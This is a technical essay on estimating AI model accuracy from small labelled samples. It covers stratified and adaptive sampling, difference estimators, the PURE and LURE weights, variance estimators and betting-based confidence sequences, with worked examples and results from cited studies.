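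In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found nearly the same thing with predictions that vary within groups. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a large collection of image classification tasks. They used the confidence of the model itself or of a larger CLIP model as predictions, and clustered the images into ten strata by predicted accuracy. Under stratified sampling, Horvitz-Thompson and the difference estimator were almost equally precise.

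Under simple random sampling with raw confidence scores, the difference estimator beat Horvitz-Thompson on many tasks but was substantially worse on some. When the scores were calibrated, it was never worse, and its error was close to that of a stratified sample. Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the scores on half of each dataset, so calibration will probably work less well for an evaluator with only 100 labels.

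Stratifying by predicted accuracy reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and about fivefold on photographs of cars, but did not reduce it on a set of video-game frames where the model's confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right. Fogliato and colleagues recommend stratified sampling with labels allocated to each group in proportion to its size, and the difference estimator when a simple random sample has already been drawn. That seems right to me only while the sampling design can still be changed, because a stratified design cannot use predictions that arrive after the grading is finished.

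### Paying for the predictions

So far the predictions have been free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget when each prediction also costs something. A cheap rater, such as a small model, scores every item at a cost of c_g, and an expensive one, such as a person, scores a random share p of them at a cost of c_h. More cheap ratings reduce the error from having seen only some items, and more expensive ratings reduce the error in the correction. With M for the mean squared error of the cheap ratings and V for the variance of the expensive ones, the best share is

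p = √( (c_g/c_h) × M/(V − M) ).

If M is at least V × c_h/(c_h + c_g), the cheap rater is not worth using and every item should go to the expensive one.

Suppose a cheap rating costs a hundredth of an expensive one, and V is 0.12, as in the running example. The group error rates have M = 0.088, so the expensive rater should score about 16% of the items, and the total cost for a given precision falls by 18%. With a much better cheap rater, with M = 0.03, the expensive rater would need to score only 6% of the items, and the cost would fall by about two thirds.

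When the cheap rater's accuracy varies between items, an item's probability of getting an expensive rating should again be proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that item, capped at 1. For right-or-wrong ratings, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate this squared error as g(1 − g), where g is the cheap rater's predicted probability that the answer is right.

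They tested both rules on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. The expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgments, and the cheap one came from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. With settings learned from comparisons between other models, the item-dependent rule needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required to estimate the win rate with a typical error of 5 points. When they used the first 200 expensive ratings to learn the settings, the gains were smaller but consistent.

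On most of the data, the item-dependent rule was only slightly better than the fixed share. It had a clear advantage on a subset that excluded the middle half of the comparisons, leaving only those where the cheap rater was most or least certain. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the cheap rater was fairly accurate on average, but its stated uncertainty hardly varied. A rule based on the true errors would often have done much better, so the main limitation is probably the estimate of uncertainty.

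The formula for p assumes an unlimited supply of new items, but a test pool has only N. In the running example, predictions reduce the variance under simple random sampling to 73% of its original value, so 75 labels with predictions give as precise an estimate as 100 without. Predicting all 1,000 losses therefore saves money only if it costs less than 25 labels, or 2.5% of the cost of a label per item. A small model easily meets that condition when experts do the grading, but it may not when the expensive rater is a program.

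## Choosing items one at a time from earlier results

Most of the designs so far fix the sampling probabilities before the evaluator scores anything. But graders often work through a sample one item at a time, and each result gives information about the items that remain. An evaluator who sees the model fail four of its first five chemistry questions may want to sample more chemistry. Statisticians call a design *adaptive* if it uses earlier results to choose later items.

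When an evaluator chooses items adaptively, it cannot compute the Horvitz-Thompson weights. They depend on each item's inclusion probability, which is an average over every way the sampling could have gone, including cases where the evaluator would have seen other labels and chosen differently in response. But the evaluator does know the probability it used to make each draw, and it can build an unbiased estimate from those probabilities instead.

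### A pool of three items

Suppose the pool has three items, A, B and C, with losses 1, 0 and 0, so L is 1/3. The evaluator scores two of them. The first draw picks A, B or C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the second picks from the remaining two in the same proportions.

The first draw picks A with probability 1/2. If it picks B or C instead, the second draw picks A with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so A's inclusion probability is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. Multiplying the first-draw probability by the number of draws gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is too high. With that value, the estimate is 1/3 if A is in the sample and 0 if it is not, so it averages 5/6 × 1/3 = 5/18, or about 0.28 instead of 0.33.

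Here the evaluator can divide by 5/6, because the probabilities don't depend on any labels. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives the two remaining items equal chances whenever the first item is an error. If the sample contains A and C, π for A is 5/6 if the model gets B right and 19/24 if it gets B wrong, because B's label would have affected the second draw if B had been drawn first. The evaluator can't tell which value applies, since B hasn't been scored. With 100 draws from 1,000 items, the number of unobserved histories like this is enormous.

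### Weighting by the probability at each step

Let q_t be the probability with which the evaluator drew the item at step t, out of the items that remained. After that draw, the evaluator can form an estimate of L from this step alone:

a_t = (1/N) × (total loss of the items scored before step t + ℓ_t/q_t),

where ℓ_t is the loss of the new item. The first part is known exactly. The second part, averaged over the possible draws, is Σ q × ℓ/q over the remaining items, which is their total loss. Each a_t therefore has the expected value L. It does not matter how the evaluator used earlier labels to choose q_t, because by step t those labels are fixed numbers.

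Leaving out the first part is a common mistake. Without replacement, an item that the evaluator has already scored cannot be drawn again, so ℓ_t/q_t estimates only the total over the remaining items. In the three-item pool, the mean of ℓ_t/(N q_t) over the two draws has an expected value of 1/4.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, call the plain average of the a_t the *plain unbiased risk estimator*, or PURE. It is unbiased, but it gives too much weight to items that happen to come up early. If an evaluator draws half of a large pool uniformly, PURE counts the first item about three times as heavily as the last. Their *levelled* version, LURE, removes this imbalance. It is the average of v_t ℓ_t over the n draws, with weights

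v_t = 1 + [(N − n)/(N − t)] × [1/((N − t + 1) q_t) − 1].

Before step t, N − t + 1 items remain, so a uniform draw would give each of them a probability of 1/(N − t + 1). The term 1/((N − t + 1) q_t) is the ratio of this probability to q_t, the probability the evaluator gave the drawn item. It is 1 for a uniform draw, less than 1 if the item was more likely to be drawn than under a uniform draw, and more than 1 if it was less likely. Subtracting 1 gives a correction that can be positive or negative and averages zero at every step.

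The fraction (N − n)/(N − t) scales the correction down. Of the N − t items left after step t, N − n will never be scored. If the evaluator ends up scoring nearly everything, it hardly matters which items had better odds at the start. If the evaluator scores the whole pool, the fraction is zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate is exactly L. (For the very last item the fraction is 0/0, but only one item remains, so q_t is 1 and the correction is zero anyway.)

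The table applies the three methods to the three-item pool.

| Outcome | Probability | Shortcut | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drawn first | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| A drawn second | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| A not drawn | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 5/18 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For example, if A comes first, q_1 is 1/2 and A's weight is 1 + (1/2) × (2/3 − 1) = 5/6, so the estimate is half the weight, 5/12. LURE has a standard error of 0.150, compared with 0.186 for PURE. Dividing by the true inclusion probability of 5/6 would give a standard error of 0.149, so LURE is almost as precise in this pool without using that probability.

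LURE is also unbiased when the evaluator changes the item probabilities after seeing an error. Suppose the model gets B wrong too, so that L is 2/3, and the evaluator gives the remaining items equal chances after an error. The six possible orders then give LURE estimates between 3/8 and 13/12, and their average, weighted by the probability of each order, is 2/3. As with Horvitz-Thompson, a single estimate can exceed 100%.

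Suppose the evaluator in the running example draws 100 of the 1,000 items one at a time, always giving each remaining hard item four times the chance of each remaining easy one. At the first draw, the LURE weight is 0.46 for a hard item and 1.54 for an easy one. By the hundredth draw, they are about 0.38 and 1.51. The standard error is about 2.7 points, the same as for the fixed-size designs with π = 0.25 and 0.0625.

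Farquhar and colleagues devised the weights for training models on actively chosen data, but first checked them on fixed models. For a linear regression and for a neural network that classified handwritten digits, the plain average overestimated the loss, while the PURE and LURE estimates centred on the right value. For the regression, where the sampling rule was poor, the PURE and LURE estimates varied a lot between runs. Neural networks trained with the corrected loss did no better, and often slightly worse, because the sampling bias had been partly cancelling the effect of overfitting. This cancellation doesn't occur in testing, where the model is already fixed, so Kossen and colleagues built active testing on LURE. Retraining their surrogate on the new labels helped most when there was very little data.

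### Why the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal

The error of the estimate from step t is Δ_t = a_t − L. Given everything the evaluator has seen before that step, Δ_t averages zero. A running total of such errors is a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can change the stakes after every round, as the evaluator can change q_t after every step, and the expected winnings are still zero because each round is fair.

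The average of the a_t is therefore unbiased, as is any weighted average whose weights the evaluator fixed in advance. LURE is one such average, and it weights step t in proportion to 1/((N − t)(N − t + 1)). The evaluator also has to fix the number of draws in advance. The next section covers the problem of stopping once the estimate looks good.

The errors of different steps are also uncorrelated. By step t the earlier error Δ_s is a known number, and Δ_t averages zero whatever that number is, so their product averages zero too. The variances therefore add as if the draws were independent.

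The step probabilities need a floor for the total variance to shrink. Farquhar and colleagues require q_t(i), the probability of drawing item i at step t, to be at least β/N for every remaining item, where β > 0 is a constant that does not change with the size of the pool. The variance of a_t is at most (1/N²) Σ ℓ_i²/q_t(i) over the remaining items, which is at most mean(ℓ_i²)/β with the floor. The variance of PURE over n steps is then at most mean(ℓ_i²)/(βn), which goes to zero as n grows. Farquhar and colleagues also assume a finite average squared loss and a pool that stays larger than the sample by a constant factor, and they prove that LURE converges under the same assumptions. A rule that always scores the item with the highest predicted loss violates the floor because it gives every other item a probability of zero, but mixing in a small share of uniform draws restores the floor.

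A central limit theorem for martingales then makes the estimate approximately normal under two conditions:

- No single step may dominate the sum. A floor on the probabilities is enough for losses between 0 and 1, since it limits how large any one error can be.
- The average variance of the steps, given what came before each of them, must settle down to a positive value as the number of steps grows.

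The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose an evaluator samples with replacement in the running example and uses the first label to choose between two designs. One has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the other, which misclassifies hard items as easy, has a standard error of 5.9 points. Across many runs, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve, which is not a normal distribution at any sample size.

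The damage is limited if the evaluator bases each run's interval on the variance of the design used in that run. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai et al., 2025) proves a version of the theorem in which the limiting variance may differ from run to run, provided that the error is divided by the standard error given the draws in that run. In the example, the right interval is about ±5.7 points for runs with the good design and ±11.6 for runs with the bad one.

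### Predictions that improve with each answer

Wu and colleagues combine step-by-step weighting with the difference estimator, for scoring a new language model on a benchmark that many older models have already taken. Their estimate from step t is

a_t = mean of g_j over the pool + (ℓ_t − g_t)/(N q_t),

where g_j is the predicted loss of question j, based on the answers before step t, and g_t is the prediction for the question drawn at step t. The final estimate is the average of the a_t. The evaluator draws each question from the whole pool, with replacement. Predictions and probabilities can both change after every answer, because each a_t is unbiased given the past.

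The method, which they call Factorized Active Querying, has four steps:

1. From the old results, fit a short list of numbers for each model and each question. Multiplying a model's numbers by a question's and adding up the products gives the log-odds of a correct answer.
2. Start the new model with the average list of the older models.
3. Draw a question, run the model on it and compute a_t.
4. Adjust the model's list to fit the new answer, recompute the predictions for all questions, and return to step 3.

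The sampling rule blends two scores. One is √(p(1 − p)) from the previous section, where p is the predicted chance of an error. The other measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the new model's overall accuracy. This second score has the most weight at the beginning, when the evaluator knows little about the model, and its weight falls to zero during the run. Wu and colleagues also raise the blended score to a power that starts near zero, which makes the early draws almost uniform.

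Finally, they mix a uniform distribution into the sampling probabilities with weight τ. Setting τ = 0.05 was robust, and it limits the correction at any step to 20 times the prediction error. At their smallest budget for MMLU-Pro, about 300 questions, a single draw could still move the estimate by up to 6.7 points.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They split the questions into two sets, one with the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and the other with 9,574 questions from five benchmarks. They used results from the older half of the models as the history and scored the newer half. They ran the method 100 times for each new model at ten budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of the questions.

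With a complete history, the effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the strongest baseline. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 draws gave the same interval width as 7,515 uniform ones. The baselines used the share of older models that answered each question correctly to predict how the new model would answer and to set the sampling probabilities, but they did not learn from its answers. Wu and colleagues picked the best baseline settings after seeing the test results, which favours the baselines.

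I trust the comparison with the baselines more than the one with uniform sampling. As Wu and colleagues describe it, their uniform sampling is plain Horvitz-Thompson under Poisson sampling, where the sample size is random. For a model with 50% accuracy, this doubles the variance compared with a uniform sample of fixed size, so part of the fourfold or fivefold gain over uniform sampling probably comes from using a high-variance version of it.

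The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy, so the average over 2,200 models does not appear to hide poor coverage for the newest ones.

### What the gains depend on

The gains come from earlier results and shrink when those results are fewer or less relevant. In the set of five benchmarks, the method still clearly beat the baselines with only 12% of the earlier results. With 0.1%, its advantage was modest and disappeared at the two largest budgets. Wu and colleagues also tried GPQA, a science benchmark with no earlier results, taking the numbers for each question from similar questions in MMLU-Pro. The effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling. They expect no gain without earlier results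 or other useful information.

The method also depends on the new model resembling the old ones. At a budget of 7.5%, the effective sample size was 5.4 times that of uniform sampling for the quarter of models whose answers were easiest to predict from history, and 2.6 times for the hardest quarter. With the newest half of the historical models removed, the ratio was 3.6. Coverage stayed within about half a percentage point of 95% in all these cases.

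The advantage of choosing questions freely also fades as the budget grows. Wu and colleagues gave the same predictions to the sequential method of Zrnic and Candès, which goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides whether to score each one. Their own method had narrower intervals at budgets below about 10% of the questions, but the other one overtook it at larger budgets. One reason is that drawing with replacement repeats questions. Even with uniform draws, about 12% of the draws at a 25% budget are repeats, and uneven probabilities make them more common. (An evaluator who keeps the answers does not have to pay for a repeat, so counting draws overstates the cost.)

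### Removing questions that have been used

Wu and colleagues tried setting the probability of a used question to zero and rescaling the others, without changing the formula for a_t. At moderate and large budgets, coverage fell well below 95%, and the estimates were hardly more accurate.

The draws no longer match the weights. Let S be the total probability of the questions that remain. The evaluator now draws question j with probability q_j/S but still divides by q_j. Averaged over the possible draws, the correction is

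(1/(N S)) × (sum of ℓ_j − g_j over the remaining questions),

when it should be 1/N times the sum over all questions. It omits the prediction errors of the used questions and inflates the others by 1/S. In the three-item pool, with predictions of zero and the original probabilities, this reproduces the shortcut, average of 5/18 included. Early in a run S is close to 1 and the error is tiny, which is why small budgets showed little harm. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping replacement.

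An evaluator who wants to avoid repeats can do so by changing the formula as well:

a_t = (1/N) × [total loss of the scored items + total prediction for the unscored items + (ℓ_t − g_t)/q_t],

where q_t is now the rescaled probability. The correction averages to the total prediction error of the unscored items, which is exactly what the middle term gets wrong. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, use this estimator with uniform draws and with the predictions scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 that they tune on earlier results. Their aim is to find the best of several models. In their tests, the predictions saved up to 46% of the model runs needed to pick the best one 95% of the time, compared with a standard method that tests the most promising model next.

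Tolochinsky and colleagues give each step's estimate equal weight, as PURE does. Later steps have fewer unscored items to estimate and better predictions, so giving them more weight would probably make the final estimate more precise.

### How much weight each step should get

Hamilton and colleagues work out such weights for a different problem, counting things in large collections of images. Their estimate from each step has the same form as in PURE, with the count in an image in place of the loss. They retrain a detector as labels arrive and draw images in proportion to the counts it predicts. The predictions affect only the choice of images and do not enter the estimate, unlike in the method of Wu and colleagues.

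Because the steps are uncorrelated, the best weight for each one is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. The variance falls during a run as the pool of unscored images shrinks. Hamilton and colleagues show that if all counts and predictions lie between two positive constants, the variance is at most proportional to (N − t)(N − t + 1). The LURE weights are proportional to 1 divided by this bound, so they are close to optimal when the detector does not improve. If the detector improves, the variance falls faster, at a rate that is not known in advance, so Hamilton and colleagues multiply the LURE weights by √t. If the improvement divides the variance by t^y, with y anywhere between 0 and 1, the variance of the combined estimate is at most 9/8 of the smallest possible.

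The √t factor is a safeguard that raises the standard error by at most 6%, even if the detector never improves. The argument for the LURE part assumes positive constants, so it does not cover right-or-wrong marks, where the loss can be zero. The estimate is still unbiased for those marks.

They tested the method on photographs of tree swallows, among other data. One photograph had 12,486 birds in 1,426 tiles, and after 50 labelled tiles the estimate was 11,977 ± 1,076. Another test was to count roosting birds in weather radar images from 11 stations. The detector's own counts were off by 378% of the true count on average, and by well over 100% after retraining. The same detector was still useful for choosing which images to label, and the resulting estimate was off by 23% after 40 labelled days and by 6% after 200.

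Retraining the detector helped from the start, with only 1% of the tiles labelled. Drawing without replacement began to help at about 10%. For most of these runs, Hamilton and colleagues used a prepared sequence of detectors, but runs with a detector retrained on their own labels gave similar errors. Retraining after every label is unnecessary. In the radar task, they retrained every ten labels, and only for the first 40.

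Each step draws only one item from its own set of probabilities, so its variance is hard to estimate. Hamilton and colleagues reuse later draws, reweighted to match the earlier probabilities, so the variance estimate for an early step improves as more items are drawn. In most experiments, the coverage of their intervals approached the intended level as labels accumulated. They also tried weighting the steps by these estimated variances, which sometimes reduced the error further, but weights that depend on the labels make the estimate slightly biased.

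For counts, costs and other quantities that vary widely, sampling items in proportion to their predicted values works well, and Active Measurement is a good choice. For right-or-wrong marks, proportional sampling gains nothing over uniform sampling. An evaluator with some earlier results should instead use the predictions in the estimate, as Wu and colleagues do, and switch to the version without replacement if the budget is a large share of the pool.

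## Confidence intervals from small weighted samples

The standard error of 3.0 points in the running example comes from a formula that needs the losses of all 1,000 items. An evaluator who has scored only about 100 of them has to estimate the standard error from those same results. The usual 95% interval is the estimated score plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors.

### Estimating the variance from the sample

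The variance is a sum over pairs of items, so Horvitz and Thompson estimated it in the same way as the score. A pair's term enters only if both items are in the sample, and they divided it by π_ij, the probability of that happening:

V̂ = (1/N²) [ Σ_i ℓ_i² (1 − π_i)/π_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (ℓ_i/π_i)(ℓ_j/π_j)(π_ij − π_i π_j)/π_ij ], with both sums over the sampled items.

Under Poisson sampling the second sum is zero, which leaves

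V̂ = (1/N²) Σ ℓ_i² (1 − π_i)/π_i².

This version is unbiased and never negative. In the running example, each sampled error on a hard item adds 12 to the sum and each sampled error on an easy item adds 240. A sample contains on average 25 hard-item errors and 2.5 easy-item errors, so the sum averages 25 × 12 + 2.5 × 240 = 900, the true value.

With a fixed sample size, many terms in the second sum are negative, and the variance estimate can fall below zero. In the earlier example, three items have coin probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the design keeps only samples of two. If the model gets all three items wrong and the sample contains the second and third, the estimated variance is −0.30, while the true variance is 0.04.

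For fixed-size designs, the Sen-Yates-Grundy estimator usually avoids this problem:

V̂ = (1/(2N²)) Σ_{i≠j} [(π_i π_j − π_ij)/π_ij] (ℓ_i/π_i − ℓ_j/π_j)², again over the sampled items.

The Sen-Yates-Grundy variance estimator gives +0.15 for the same sample. *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods* (Greene and Dasgupta, 2026) explains that this estimator cannot be negative when π_ij ≤ π_i π_j for every pair. It is the wrong formula for Poisson sampling, however, because π_ij then equals π_i π_j for every pair and the estimated variance is zero whatever the results are.

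### Pairs that never appear together

Both estimators divide by π_ij, and neither is generally unbiased if some pairs have π_ij = 0. No sample ever contains such a pair, so its contribution to the variance is unobservable. Aronow and Samii prove that the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate is then off, on average, by

(1/N²) Σ ℓ_i ℓ_j, summed over the pairs with π_ij = 0.

If losses are never negative, this error can only make the interval too wide on average. The difference estimator uses prediction errors, which can have either sign, so its variance estimate can also be too small. The Sen-Yates-Grundy estimate is too small on average unless ℓ_i/π_i is the same for both items in every such pair.

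With pivotal sampling in the running example, the Sen-Yates-Grundy variance estimate is zero in every sample. The design picks one item from each group of four hard items and one from each group of sixteen easy items, independently across groups. Two items from the same group never appear together, so the only pairs in the estimate come from different groups, and their terms are zero because π_ij = π_i π_j.

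In 2013, Aronow and Samii proposed a correction that keeps the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate from being too small on average, whatever the signs of the values. When two items can never be sampled together, the product of their losses can't be observed. But |xy| is at most (x² + y²)/2, so the evaluator can bound the product using the squares of the two losses, which can be estimated separately. If item i can never appear with m_i other items, the correction adds m_i ℓ_i²/π_i to the sum for each sampled item i. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) uses this version with squares, and *Conservative bias correction for the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimator under non-measurability* gives a general version in which the two losses can have different exponents.

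Aronow and Samii's method can greatly overestimate the variance when some pairs of items cannot appear together in the sample. Klosin and Roth instead group items into clusters so that any two such items are in the same cluster. Their method overestimates the variance only to the extent that the clusters' total losses differ. In simulations based on an anti-bullying experiment in schools, its intervals had good coverage and were shorter on average than Aronow and Samii's in every setting.

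The table compares the variance estimators for pivotal sampling in the running example, with the list in random order within the hard items and within the easy items. It shows the square root of each estimator's average variance estimate, in points.

| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| True value | 2.7 |
| Sen-Yates-Grundy | 0 |
| Horvitz-Thompson | 3.0 |
| Aronow and Samii | 4.2 |
| Klosin and Roth | 2.9 |

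In this example, Klosin and Roth's formula reduces to the variance estimate for draws with replacement, which is the standard choice for pivotal sampling. Aronow and Samii's correction is unnecessary here because the losses are never negative.

Sometimes the π_ij are positive but unknown. Greene and Dasgupta study a version of pivotal sampling in which neighbours are items with similar features, for example essays with similar sentence length and vocabulary. An evaluator can estimate the π_ij by simulating the design many times and counting how often each pair appears, but Greene and Dasgupta found that noise in these counts can make the variance estimate too high. They tried treating a pair as independent unless a statistical test showed otherwise, which worked well when the features predicted the outcome closely and less well otherwise. Their other method fits a model to the scored items,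 uses it to predict outcomes for the rest of the pool, and repeatedly samples from the completed pool with the original design. It was more stable when the outcomes were noisy, so it is probably the better choice for right-or-wrong marks, which are hard to predict item by item.

### How the usual interval fails

An unbiased variance estimate can still produce a bad interval. The table shows what happens in the running example under Poisson sampling when the sample contains the expected 25 hard errors and different numbers of easy errors.

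| Easy errors in sample | Probability | Estimate | Estimated standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 10.0% | 1.7 | 6.6% to 13.4% |
| 1 | 20.2% | 11.6% | 2.3 | 7.0% to 16.2% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 13.2% | 2.8 | 7.7% to 18.7% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 14.8% | 3.2 | 8.5% to 21.1% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 4.2 | 11.4% to 27.8% |

When the sample contains no errors on easy items, the interval misses the true error rate of 14%. The estimate is too low, and the standard error is too small because the missing errors would have contributed two thirds of the variance. Because the estimate and its standard error shrink together, the interval is narrowest when the estimate makes the model look best.

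The interval contains 14% in about 91.4% of all possible samples. It lies entirely below 14% in 8.0% of samples, which makes the model look better than it is, and entirely above 14% in only 0.6%.

The problem remains with stratified sampling. With exactly 50 hard and 50 easy items, about 7% of samples contain no errors on easy items. If such a sample has 25 errors on hard items, its interval is even narrower, from 7.6% to 12.4%. Sampling in proportion to the expected loss makes the problem worse, because easy items then have π = 0.036 and 23% of samples contain no errors on them.

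Increasing the sample to 200 items, with the same relative probabilities, reduces the share of samples that contain no easy error to only 0.5%. Wu and colleagues reported good coverage with more than 200 sampled questions, and their method also limits how much a single answer can count.

### What to check before trusting the interval

The most common diagnostic is an *effective sample size* computed from the weights w_i = 1/π_i alone:

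(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², over the sampled items.

For 50 hard and 50 easy items, the effective sample size is 1,000²/13,600, or about 74. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the losses, so it counts the variance added by uneven weights but not the variance removed by sampling more heavily where the errors are. The design's actual variance is about the same as that of 135 items sampled with equal probabilities under Poisson sampling. A more serious problem is that the formula gives 74 whether the sample contains three errors on easy items or none.

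The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high when a sample misses most of the pool. In the earlier example where easy items had π = 3/N, about 9% of samples contain no easy items, even though easy items make up 80% of the pool. Every weight in such a sample is 4, so the effective sample size equals the number of scored items, its maximum.

One right-or-wrong answer can add at most the largest weight divided by N to the estimate. This maximum is 1.6 points in the running example and 33 points in the example with π = 3/N. The evaluator should find the largest weight over the whole pool, because the item with that weight is the least likely to be in the sample. A small maximum doesn't guarantee a reliable interval, because many items can share the largest weight, as 800 of the 1,000 items do in the running example, where it is 16.

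The most useful check for right-or-wrong marks is to count the errors at each weight level. The failed sample has 25 errors at weight 4 and none at weight 16, but the model may still get some easy items wrong. If the pool contained 46 easy errors, a sample would miss all of them 5% of the time, since 0.9375⁴⁶ is about 0.05. Seeing no errors at weight w is compatible with up to about 3w errors in the pool. Adding 46 errors to the estimate raises it from 10% to 14.6%, which is a better guide to the upper end than the interval's 13.4%.

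If every item has its own sampling probability, the evaluator has to group the weights into ranges, and this count depends on the grouping. For costs or response times, the count also doesn't indicate how large an unsampled value might be.

### Guarantees at any sample size

The normal interval relies on a large-sample approximation. Concentration inequalities avoid it and use only the range of possible values. For n independent draws whose values lie in a range of width r, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval with half-width

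r × √(ln 40 / (2n)).

For 100 uniform draws of right-or-wrong marks, r is 1 and the half-width is 13.6 points. For 100 draws with replacement under the running example's probabilities, an error on an easy item counts as 1.6, so r is 1.6 and the half-width is 21.7 points, compared with about 5.7 points for the normal interval. The uneven design is more precise than uniform sampling, but its guaranteed interval is wider because the bound depends on the largest possible value and not on how rarely that value occurs.

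When an estimator uses predictions and very small sampling probabilities, such bounds can be too wide to be useful. Wu and colleagues mix in 5% uniform sampling, so a single correction can be as large as 20 in either direction on a 0-to-1 scale. At 1,200 labels, a standard bound for adaptive draws then gives a half-width of 20 × √(2 ln 40 / 1,200) = 1.57, which is wider than the whole scale.

### Intervals that stay valid under early stopping

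A 95% interval is meant for a sample size that the evaluator fixed in advance. An evaluator who checks the interval after every item and stops when it looks good gives it many chances to miss the true score. Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough is especially risky with weighted samples, because the narrow intervals come from samples with few heavily weighted errors.

A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each item, and the probability that all of them contain L is at least 95%. The evaluator can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins published the idea in 1967. A modern way to build these intervals, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) develop in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, treats every possible value of L as a game of chance:

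1. For each candidate value m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that L is not m.
2. Before each draw, the gambler picks a stake λ_t. After the draw, the evaluator multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ_t(a_t − m), where a_t is an unbiased estimate of L from that draw alone. The stake must be small enough that the money can never become negative.
3. If the money for a candidate m ever reaches 20 units, the evaluator drops m for good. The values that remain form the interval.

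If m is the true value, the game is fair, and the gambler's money averages 1 unit at every step. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1/20. The evaluator drops the true value only if that happens, so the sequence is valid at the 95% level.

Suppose the evaluator draws items uniformly with replacement, tests m = 0.30 and always uses λ = −1, which bets that the error rate is below 30%. A correct answer multiplies the money by 1.3 and an error multiplies it by 0.3. If the error rate is 30%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1. After 60 answers with 8 errors, the gambler has 1.3⁵² × 0.3⁸, or about 55 units, and the evaluator rules out 30%. In practice the stakes depend on the results so far, and the gambler usually splits the money between betting that L is higher and betting that it is lower.

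Sampling without replacement changes the value the gambler bets against, as *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), also by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, explains. If L is m and the scored items contain S errors, the remaining items must contain Nm − S errors. In a pool of 1,000 with m = 0.14, if the first 50 items contain 10 errors, the other 950 must have an error rate of 130/950, or 13.7%, so the gambler then bets against 13.7% instead of 14%. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) mentions election audits as an application, since a tight sequence lets auditors stop counting ballots earlier.

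### Uneven sampling with early stopping

The weights from uneven sampling restrict the bets. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine betting with the predictions and step-by-step weights of Wu and colleagues. For the money to stay positive, a bet that L is below m can be at most

1/(1 − m + 1/(N h)),

where h is the smallest probability of drawing any question. With m = 0.30, the limit is 0.59 under uniform sampling. With the 5% uniform mix of Wu and colleagues, the smallest possible h is 0.05/N and the limit is 0.048. The gambler must make tiny bets throughout the run to guard against a draw that may never happen.

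Hsu and Shekhar simulated benchmarks of 500 questions and measured how many draws it took to get an interval narrower than a target between 5 and 15 points. They first gave the method the true probability of a correct answer for each question. Even then, choosing questions to make the gambler's money grow fastest took many more draws than uniform sampling. An alternative to betting, which compares how likely each answer is under the predictions and under the candidate value, usually needed fewer draws, but its performance worsened more than betting's when the predictions were wrong.

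They then replaced the true probabilities with predictions learned from earlier models' results on MMLU-Pro and simulated five kinds of new model, with 16 runs each. None of the four sampling rules was best for all five kinds. Betting with uniform sampling, the simplest combination, was competitive for all of them.

These results are preliminary. The implementation tests only a grid of candidate values, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that it is not a valid confidence sequence in general. The draws are also with replacement, which is a poor fit for a pool of 500 questions because 500 uniform draws reach only about 316 different ones, while scoring all 500 once would give the exact answer.

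*CELEUS* (2026) samples without replacement, using the same formula as Tolochinsky and colleagues but with a surrogate's predictions and uneven probabilities. Each remaining item's probability is at least 0.4 times what it would be under uniform sampling, so no prediction error gets a weight of more than 2.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the bets can stay reasonably large.

The experiments estimated the error rates of four large language models (Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek 67B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 2.5 72B) on three classification tasks. Surrogates with 7 or 8 billion parameters supplied the predictions. Each run stopped when the 95% interval was at most 5 points wide. The table shows the median number of labels over six surrogate-target pairs and 50 runs.

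| Task | Items in pool | Standard betting, uniform sampling | CELEUS without surrogate or uneven sampling | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

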